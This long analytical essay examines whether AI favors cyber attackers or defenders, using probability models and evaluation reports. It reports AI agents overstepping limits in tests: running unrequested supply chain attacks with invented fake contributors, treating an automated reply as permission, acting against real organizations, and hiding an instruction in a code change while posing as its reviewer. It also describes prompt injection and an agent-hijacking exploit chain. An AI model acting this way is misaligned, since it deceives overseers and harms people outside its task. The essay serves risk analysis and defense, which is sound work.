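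His argument applies best to live systems. A software company that repairs a program before release can tell fairly clearly whether the repair worked, since the exploit should then fail and the program should still pass its other tests. Lydia Zhang, president of the security vendor Ridge Security Technology, described such a case in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. Her company combined a testing tool with a coding agent and reduced an organization's critical vulnerabilities from ten to none in four runs. A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals, but it shows that a machine can count the results of some defensive work.

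Attackers don't always get a clear signal. Chismon's own examples of the attacker's problems include avoiding detection. A gang that hears nothing after a break-in can't tell whether the victim missed it or is watching. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected, also in Global Security Mag, that an attacker can't give an agent broad access and walk away. If the agent scans the wrong target or leaves evidence, its operator may go to prison, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks a connection usually faces an outage review.

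Chismon's asymmetry therefore looks real but narrower than the maxim implies. It is strongest when an attacker wants something simple and doesn't mind noise, and when the defender has to change a system that people are using. His forecast that AI-enabled attacks will outgrow automated defense has not yet been confirmed. Martin noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

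### Whether better obedience helps defenders most

A defender could accept all of this and still expect to gain most from more steerable models. If defenders hold back because an agent might exceed its instructions, a model that keeps to its limits removes their main obstacle, whereas attackers had less reason to wait in the first place. The British government's plans fit this view. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC wants its proposed Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents, to change systems safely and reliably within parameters set by their owners.

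Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the careless version of a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the user can't detect mistakes, it completes the whole job in 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, of attempts. The careful version gets each step right 99 percent of the time and completes the job in 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, of attempts. Now suppose that a clear signal reveals each mistake and the user can try each step up to three times. The careless version then completes the job in about 85 percent of attempts, and the careful version almost always does. Better steerability therefore raises the success rate from 1 to 82 percent for a defender who can't check or retry, but only from 85 to nearly 100 percent for an attacker who can.

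But the reply assumes that newer models stay within their limits better. In September 2026, AISI published evidence against a simple version of that assumption. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulation with no live systems. The researchers were looking for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that others will install. Nobody had asked the model for such an attack, and the software was outside the task's scope.

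Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the even older GPT-5.5. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, after Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts, it found a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it, and invented contributors to submit the code. The fake contributors first sent harmless changes and praised one another's work, and the reviewer eventually approved the malicious change.

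AISI then tightened its wording and restricted the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. In some runs it treated the reply as approval, even though it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

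These percentages reflect both obedience and ability, because a model must attempt an attack and have the skill to finish it. If Sol and Astra had each attempted an attack in 30 percent of runs, and Sol had finished 21 percent of its attempts and Astra 97 percent, their completion rates would be almost exactly what they are. But AISI reported that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference. AISI also acknowledged that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

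OpenAI reached a more favorable conclusion from its own tests, writing in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for one test, in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different tasks and incentives to break restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

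Earlier tests had already shown that a model can have one part of steerability without the other, pursuing its goal but breaking the rules it was given. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests.

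AISI disclosed that agents in another evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and Sol for the other two. The instructions were partly at fault. They named the networks the agents could attack but didn't specify how the agents could use the open internet, according to OpenAI. AISI has also attributed such behavior to the agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective, SecurityBrief UK reports. Users value that persistence because it helps get the job done, but it can also lead an agent to exceed its limits.

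A new generation of models is therefore not necessarily more steerable than the last. A model can get better at pursuing goals while getting worse, in some settings, at keeping to limits, which is the part of steerability that defenders need most. That combination helps an attacker who cares only about the goal.

Even a real improvement may do little for defenders until it is large. Suppose, using invented amounts, that an unattended run of an agent saves a hospital $2,000 of staff time, but an out-of-scope action costs it $200,000. The hospital should use the agent only if it exceeds its limits in fewer than 1 percent of runs. A gang that earns $2,000 from an average run, and loses $4,000 of servers and accounts when its agent strays, can tolerate such mistakes in up to half of its runs. Reducing the rate from 29 to 6 percent would make the gang's runs more profitable, but the hospital still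 shouldn't use its agent. A further reduction to 0.5 percent would make the agent worth using for the hospital and add little to the gang's profit. AISI's rates don't show how often a hospital's agent would stray. If a stray action were likely to lead the police to the gang, as Krell suggests it might, the gang's threshold could fall close to the hospital's.

### Instructions that an attacker has planted

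A model that follows instructions more exactly helps a defender only if the instructions come from the defender. An attacker can hide commands in an email, a web page or a code comment, and a language model may follow them because it receives them as text, just like its user's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the model is an agent.

If the careful version of the hospital's model follows every instruction it reads more exactly than the careless version does, that includes instructions planted by an attacker. It is safer only if it gives priority to the technician's instructions and treats all other text as information. Following instructions accurately and recognizing whose instructions to follow are separate skills, and a developer can improve the first without improving the second.

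The danger depends on what the agent can do. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two ordinary software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless because of the product's other protections. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), combining them with agent hijacking produced an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, the attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws, but the case shows how planted text can help an attacker exploit a minor flaw.

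Agents can plant instructions too. The programmer Simon Willison describes one example from AISI's incident with real organizations, in which an agent submitted a change to someone else's software with a hidden instruction inside it and then, under a second identity, pretended to have reviewed the code. Any project that lets a model review contributions would be exposed to this kind of attack.

Every outside document an agent reads is therefore another possible route of attack. A defensive agent can hardly avoid such documents, because its work includes reading suspicious emails, logs of strangers' activity and unfamiliar code. EHO Musings, a security newsletter, criticizes the habit of recommending agents as a remedy when agents are themselves a significant source of security lapses.

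Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November 2026 the NCSC advised organizations to place decoys where no legitimate user would go, to give early warning and use up an attacking agent's time and budget. But mistakes usually harm the two sides unequally. An attacker's agent that follows a decoy may waste a few hundred dollars of computing, while a defender's agent that follows a planted command may already hold the passwords the attacker wants.

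Organizations can reduce this risk by giving agents less power. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time and asks organizations to consider what would happen if someone manipulated the agent. These limits also restrict defense, since an agent that can't change the firewall can't use it to block an intruder at night. A hospital may reasonably limit its agent to reading the logs and waking a technician. An attacker who plants text in those logs might then make the agent report that nothing is wrong, but would still have to get past the firewall without the agent's help.

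## How the numbers of attackers and defenders matter

A better model makes a gang that already attacks people more effective. It may also reach people who have long wanted to attack somebody but didn't know how. The systemic balance therefore depends on how many people can attack and defend, as well as on how well each does it.

### Motive and means

An attacker needs both a motive and the means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to sabotage a country's power stations through their computers, and 10 of them have the skill. A new model supplies enough skill to raise that number to 200. Each skilled person makes one attempt a year and succeeds with a probability of 0.1 percent, independently of the others. If n people attack and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

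1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

That chance is about 1 percent a year with 10 attackers and about 18 percent with 200. The whole increase comes from the 190 additional people, who already wanted to attack and now have the ability.

When the chances are small, the formula gives almost exactly n × p. To get the yearly risk back to 1 percent, defenders therefore have to cut each attacker's chance twentyfold, from 0.1 to 0.005 percent. If they cut it only tenfold, the country's yearly risk would be about 2 percent, twice what it was before the model.

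Attackers may also try more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of actors by the number of attempts each one makes, first with AI and then without, and calls the ratio of the first product to the second the volume uplift. In the power station example, the uplift is 20. If each of the 200 attackers made five attempts a year, the uplift would be 100, and the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent.

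In that work's scenarios, the number of attacks generally rises, partly because new actors join in, though it falls for the most capable espionage groups. These are estimates, not counts of real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how such estimates are made. Experts judge how a model's measured abilities would change each factor in the risk, and a simulation combines their judgments.

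There may be reasons why so few people have had both motive and skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that software companies pay well for many of the skills an intruder needs, so people who could attack often have a comfortable legal job instead. Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, said in an interview (Computer Weekly, *Ciaran Martin*, 2025) that the most dangerous capabilities used to stay with the most capable actors, who tended to be fairly rational and aware of the risks of escalation. Both limits weaken when anyone can get the skill by subscribing to an AI model.

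### Harms that add up and single catastrophes

The chance of at least one success is the right figure when a single success would be a disaster. For most crime it isn't. A theft from one clinic adds to the losses from all the other thefts, and what matters is the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for the expected harm that AI adds through one type of attack:

N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀

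Here N is the number of attacks, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. If each successful attack in the example stole $5 million, AI would raise expected losses by $950,000 a year, from $50,000 to $1 million.

The two kinds of harm respond differently as the pool of attackers grows. The table keeps each attacker's chance at 0.1 percent.

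| Attackers | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

For thefts, the relevant figures are in the middle column. Each additional attacker adds the same expected loss, so a government that halves the number of attackers halves the expected loss, whether it starts from 200 or 10,000.

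For a catastrophe, the right-hand column matters, and the benefit of a partial remedy depends heavily on the size of the pool. Halving a pool of 200 attackers reduces the yearly risk from 18 to about 10 percent, but halving a pool of 10,000 only reduces it from near certainty to 99.3 percent. Restrictions on access to a model therefore do the most to prevent a catastrophe while few people have the capability. Once many people have it, only a large cut in each attacker's chance of success will help.

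Defenders also have time to learn from additive harms. Insurers and hospitals can spend more on security when they see losses rising, but defenders may not discover a catastrophic capability until someone has used it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person would still have had trouble destroying a civilization, because that would mean carrying bombs to hundreds of cities. But hundreds of people might each have destroyed one city, out of hatred or curiosity, or for extortion. If one adult in 10 million would do this, a world of 5 billion adults would contain 500 such people.

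Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

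The part of the hypothesis about numbers is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. He compares two cases in which a five-person team of moderate skill works for a year. In the first, the team makes a single small nuclear device. That world would be terrible, but most cities would probably survive. In the second, the team makes a pathogen that kills billions when released at a single point, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. A technology can therefore be ruinous if it makes moderate harm extremely easy, because many incidents add up, or if it makes extreme harm moderately easy, because one incident is enough.

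The main objection is that the historical record shows no trend in this direction. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early release of Bostrom's paper. He noted that many people in technology warn that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons roughly equal. Sandberg added that heavier weapons need large support teams, and that he had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

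Hanson's objection is a strong reply to anyone who says the world is already becoming vulnerable in this way, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, which is about technologies that may not exist yet. And Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident the hypothesis is false.

Sandberg's remark about support teams gives a reason to worry about AI. If lone attackers couldn't use the heaviest weapons because they had no team, a model that does much of a team's work could remove that obstacle. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that thieves don't pay what it cost to build the weapon they steal. Likewise, someone who downloads a published model doesn't pay to train it, though neither this point nor Sandberg's supplies the missing data.

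Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the rival Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He observes that we can't tell from physics alone which hypothesis is right. For example, whether a given molecule could start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it.

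### One repair for many users

Any count of attackers should come with a count of defenders, who are far more numerous. Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that protective technologies such as vaccines can offset dangerous ones. In the discussion below the essay, a critic granted that far more people want to avoid an existential catastrophe than to cause one, but objected that a protection must be deployed as well as invented, and that an attacker might act before enough people have it. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends much more on relative costs. For example, if a virus costs $5 per infection, the vaccine might have to cost $1 per dose.

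Deployment is easiest when one organization can protect everyone else. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a database program, that human reviewers had missed. The flaw was fixed before the new version was released, so its users were protected without having to do anything. No attacker gains similar leverage from there being many attackers. Ciaran Martin made the same point in the Computer Weekly interview, saying that criminals search for vulnerabilities to exploit them and defenders search to patch them, which by and large should favor defenders.

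But a developer can repair only its own program. It can't update a clinic's old server or train the receptionist to recognize a fraudulent email. The clinic depends on its own money and staff for that, and the millions of other defenders can do little to help.

### Organizations that lag behind

Murphy and Stone argue that most discussion of the cyber balance tacitly assumes defenders like Google, which they call leading-edge organizations because they know their risks and can act on them quickly. They believe a large share of companies are trailing-edge organizations, which run old software, have few security staff, and install patches late. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the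 past year.

Such neglect has often gone unexploited because skilled attackers were scarce, as Zhuo and colleagues also argue. AI agents can change this by making attacks cheaper. In an invented example, a successful break-in at a clinic earns a gang $20,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt brings in $2,000 on average. If the skilled labor for an attempt costs $5,000, the gang leaves the clinic alone. If an agent does the same work for $200, attacking becomes profitable. The clinic would then have to cut the gang's chance of success from 10 percent to less than 1 percent to make attacks unprofitable again.

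Cheaper attempts and more attackers therefore expose organizations that used to escape notice. Murphy and Stone conclude that for these organizations it hardly matters whether AI favors offense or defense in general, because an advantage for defenders who invest in security doesn't protect a company that hasn't made that investment.

Murphy and Stone agree that AI can also help defenders by helping vendors write and review code, listing a company's machines, and spotting suspicious traffic. Companies that are slow to improve their security will get some of this help automatically if they buy their software from a leading-edge firm. But an inventory of machines or a traffic monitor has to fit each company's own mixture of old and new systems, which takes money and staff. Even a large company with a security department can be slow to do this work. Years before the 2017 breach at Equifax, an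 American credit reporting agency, an audit had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory. Equifax still failed to patch an old web application after a warning in March 2017, and attackers used it to take records on about 148 million Americans.

Waiting until an attack comes is also riskier than it looks. One company that suffers a breach can hire consultants the next day, but if thousands suffer breaches in the same year, there won't be enough consultants. A breach also harms the company's customers, because criminals steal their identities.

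Much of this argument is a forecast. The surveys and the Equifax case show that many organizations are poorly defended, but not how many new attackers will attack them. The limited rise in attacks by September 2026 suggests that weak defenses and cheap tools don't immediately lead to a surge in attacks.

### Cheaper computing and the lead of the largest investors

The number of people with access to a dangerous capability also depends on what it costs to train a model that has it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

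performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts money into a number of operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance each year. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

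This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance, so those who already spend the most reach levels nobody has reached before.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on training, a smaller firm spends $1 million and an individual spends $10,000. A model that can find serious software flaws initially costs $10 billion to train, and the cost falls a hundredfold in each period. The company can train one after one period, the firm after two and the individual after three. All three then have the dangerous capability, but the company is still far ahead because it can train a model that costs 10,000 times as much as the individual's.

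Attackers who can use other people's models don't have to wait that long. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer can sell access to a model and keep some control, or publish its parameters, which it can't undo. Publication immediately gives the individual in the example the company's current model, and stealing the parameters does the same for a thief. However, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than anyone else, which lengthens their lead.

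A lead in AI capability protects people if the better model can find and fix the weaknesses that attackers with weaker models would exploit, and if the fixes reach people before those attackers do. Both conditions can hold for software vulnerabilities. A company whose model is a year ahead could use that year to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used programs. But a clinic that uses those programs benefits only if the company shares its findings and somebody installs the fixes.

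A lead is worth less when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders could hardly improve and everyone else caught up. A rich defender may still be able to run more copies of the model than an attacker. If the extra copies aren't enough, the result depends on whether the capability both sides share favors offense or defense.

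In some fields, even a large lead in AI capability may not help defenders. Pilz and colleagues give the example of models that predict protein structure. A somewhat weaker model might help someone develop a toxic agent, while even a very capable one may not easily find a cure. Any cure would also have to reach patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

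Protein models may also spread sooner than the three-actor example suggests. Pilz and colleagues report that training AlphaFold, a leading protein predictor, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. When a dangerous model takes so little computing to train, the largest investors may not be the first to develop it, and may have little time to prepare.

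### Independence, skill and motive

The rise from 1 to 18 percent assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently. That is doubtful if they all give similar instructions to the same model, because they may find the same flaws and fail against the same defenses. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 nobody can get in, and in the remaining year the model finds a flaw that gives every attacker a 10 percent chance. Each attacker's average chance is still 0.1 percent a year, but the yearly chance of at least one success is about 0.65 percent with 10 attackers and only 1 percent with 200.

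Correlation of this kind makes the number of attackers matter much less for a catastrophe that needs only one success. Where harms add up, the expected total stays the same, but about 20 of the 200 attackers succeed together in the bad year. More may follow if attackers attract others to an unrepaired flaw, as *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes.

The calculation also uses the same success rate for newcomers and veterans. If the 190 newcomers succeed only 0.01 percent of the time, the yearly risk rises to about 3 percent instead of 18 percent. The effect of a larger pool therefore depends heavily on whether the model makes its users competent or merely willing to try.

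For a model to add attackers, a lack of skill must also be what held them back. In computer crime, there is fair but indirect evidence that it was. Murphy and Stone cite the ransomware gang Conti, whose internal records listed unfilled jobs that required considerable training. For nuclear weapons, material is the tighter limit, and a model can't supply it. Nielsen quotes the American weapons designer Ted Taylor, who thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. In biology, an attacker may need a laboratory and practiced hands as well as knowledge. Researchers have begun testing how far a model can make up for novices' lack of practice. If only the 10 people who already had the skill have access to a laboratory, the model adds no one to the pool of attackers, because the other 190 have nowhere to do the work.

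The number of people with a motive is also unlikely to stay constant. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because investigators rely on human habits such as reused code and working hours. If fear of arrest then deters fewer people, the group with a motive might grow from 1,000 to 2,000. With the same share of skilled people, there would be 400 attackers and a yearly risk of 33 percent. Bostrom also expects imitation, since the first attack with a new weapon would give many people the idea.

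In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual grows and shrinks with political conditions. He proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant part of it, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the idea raises a fair doubt about the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy. If surveillance stopped half of all attackers but the resentment it caused doubled the number of people with a motive, as many attackers would remain at large as before.

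## One success for the attacker, every case for the defender

Each additional attacker raises the chance that somebody gets in, and so does each additional way in, even if there is only one attacker. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) gives the usual maxim that defenders must secure vast attack surfaces, while "attackers need only succeed once."

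Computer security also has the opposite maxim, that an intruder has to stay hidden at every step because the defender needs to notice them only once. Both maxims are claims about probability, and some arithmetic shows the assumptions behind each.

### Many ways in

Withers argues that most modern programs contain so many vulnerabilities that nobody can practically find and fix them all, and that exploiting one is typically easier than patching every one.

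Suppose a network has k points at which an attacker could get in, and each point holds with probability h, independently of the others. All of them hold with probability hᵏ, so the chance that at least one falls is

1 − hᵏ

If a defender has 100 points to protect and each holds 99 percent of the time, at least one fails about 63 percent of the time. If each holds 99.9 percent of the time, at least one fails about 10 percent of the time. With 1,000 points, each has to hold 99.99 percent of the time to keep that chance at about 10 percent. Each new website or staff account therefore requires all the others to be more secure to keep the overall risk the same.

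Withers thinks that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but that cost might change this. A conventional scanning tool costs almost nothing to run again, so a defender can use it on everything. The most capable AI models perform better the longer they run, but they also cost more. Suppose a thorough search costs $400 per point. A hospital with 1,000 points would pay $400,000 to search them all, while a gang that picks ten would pay $4,000. Withers notes that the price of any given level of capability has been falling at least tenfold a year, so the argument depends on the newest models finding flaws that last year's models miss.

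In practice, points rarely fail independently. Suppose all 100 points run the same program, and there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens all of them. Each point still has a 1 percent chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 63 percent to 1 percent. If half of each point's risk comes from a shared flaw and half is its own, the chance is about 40 percent. In all three cases the hospital loses one point on average. Correlation makes break-ins rarer but larger, which is worse for a thief who needs only one way in and better for a saboteur who wants to stop the whole hospital at once.

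The overlap between what the two sides find, which Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted to measure, matters just as much. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) imagines a defender whose agent finds and blocks a million techniques and vulnerabilities, and an attacker whose weaker agent finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If both agents draw at random from the same pool, and the defender's million makes up 99.9 percent of it, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding a way in. But if the defender's agent finds everything the attacker's agent finds, the attacker has no way in and would need an equally capable agent.

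### Every step unseen

An attacker needs only one of the possible ways into a network but has to complete every step of the intrusion. In Lohn's example, an intruder may have to avoid triggering a firewall when contacting a machine, an antivirus program when installing software, and a monitor for unusual traffic when sending data out. One mistake can end the attack. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online reference page that draws on guidance from Britain's NCSC, offers the maxim that attackers must be stealthy every time, while defenders only need to catch them once.

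If an intrusion takes n steps, and the defender notices each step with probability d, independently of the others, the whole intrusion passes unseen with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

If an intrusion takes 32 steps and the defender has a 5 percent chance of detecting each one, about 19 percent of intrusions go undetected. At 10 percent per step, only about 3 percent do. The formula is the same as for an attacker with many ways in, except that here the defender is the one who needs to succeed only once. This is encouraging for defenders, because a detector that misses most steps can still catch most intruders.

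The defender's odds are worse when missed detections cluster in the same intrusions. If 5 percent of hospitals monitor everything and the rest monitor nothing, the average chance of detection per step is still 5 percent, but 95 percent of intrusions go undetected.

Because an alert can go unread, d has to be the chance that somebody recognizes the intrusion and acts on it. If a hospital's monitoring software examines a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff get 1,000 false alarms a day and may miss the real one. Lohn observes that logs and alerts already overwhelm defenders, who throw away potentially useful data to keep the volume manageable. AI models can read far more of this data, but an attacker may be able to disguise an intrusion so that the model overlooks it.

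### A simulated attack of 32 steps

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which can be used to estimate values for these formulas. An attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network as about 20 machines in four sections and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

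In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

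If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30 percent of the time would complete each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3 percent. A model that finishes 60 percent of the time would complete each step about 98.4 percent of the time. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Defenders can benefit too, because any measure that makes each step slightly less reliable makes a long attack much less likely to succeed.

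These figures are only an illustration. The steps are not equally hard. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. A model can also retry a failed step within the same run, so many runs probably end because the model uses up its budget while stuck. AISI found that models were still making progress at the largest budget it tested.

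The figure per step also depends on how finely AISI divides the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, and the two success rates then imply 87.5 percent and 94.5 percent per milestone. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so luck could explain much of the difference between April and May.

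The more important limitation is that the network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The tests therefore measured whether a model could complete every step, but not whether it could do so undetected. If a defender had had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step and had expelled the intruder at once, the 30 percent success rate would have fallen to about 6 percent, and the 60 percent rate to about 12 percent.

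### Tests with defenses in place

According to Help Net Security, the defenses on AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches each computer for malicious activity. AISI had not planted any route for the attacker to find. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur counts 12 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 by GPT-6 Astra, so automated protection alone didn't stop either model.

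AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. But the tests included no people or AI agents to respond to an intrusion. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the tests gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

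The median successful run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a human team would have had time to notice the intrusion. If a team had a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, GPT-6 Astra would stay hidden for its whole run about 1 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would do so about 20 percent of the time, even if it were no stealthier.

Some evidence indicates that models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding. In individual challenges run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51. These results come from one company's challenges, but they suggest that a model can get better at attacking without getting much better at avoiding detection.

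In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first had an AI agent attack simulated networks with no live defenders, then repeated the attack while other AI agents hardened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them.

| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Attacker facing AI defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test networks of 6 and 30 machines | Reached every target | Reached none, against the best defensive arrangement |
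| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45 percent fewer machines and advanced a third as fast |

This is the strongest evidence here for the defender's maxim, though the defensive agents also blocked routes into the networks, so noticing the attacker explains only part of the result. The best arrangement on the smaller networks relied on defenders with wide powers. In a simulation, such agents can change machines without interrupting anyone's real work, and that interruption is what worries Chismon. Most of the researchers also work for two security companies with an interest in the result.

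Noticing the attacker once may not be enough, because the defender must notice in time and then do several other things correctly. One of their defenders, a smaller model, detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the larger defensive model did, and it removed malicious software that the larger model had left in place. But it didn't replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

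### What cheap repetition adds

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Repeated tries can also be inexpensive. AISI puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost about $850.

Cheaper models allow more tries. The same run costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model with public weights. For the price of one $85 run with a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker could buy 71 runs of the cheaper model. Each of those runs would need only about a 0.5 percent chance of success to give the attacker the same 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

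Repetition doesn't help, though, if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than the other models AISI compared it with, and if it can never complete one of the steps, it will still fail after 71 runs. The 97 percent figure also applies only when chance determines which tries succeed. If a model can always break into 30 percent of networks and never into the other 70 percent, ten tries against a randomly chosen network still give it only a 30 percent chance of getting in.

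Failed tries may also alert the defender. Let q be the chance that a try succeeds, and a the chance that a failed try leads the defender to shut the attacker out for good. The chance of success within N tries is

q × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − q)(1 − a)

For ten tries at 30 percent each, this gives:

| Chance that a failed try shuts the attacker out | Chance of success within ten tries |
| --- | --- |
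| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

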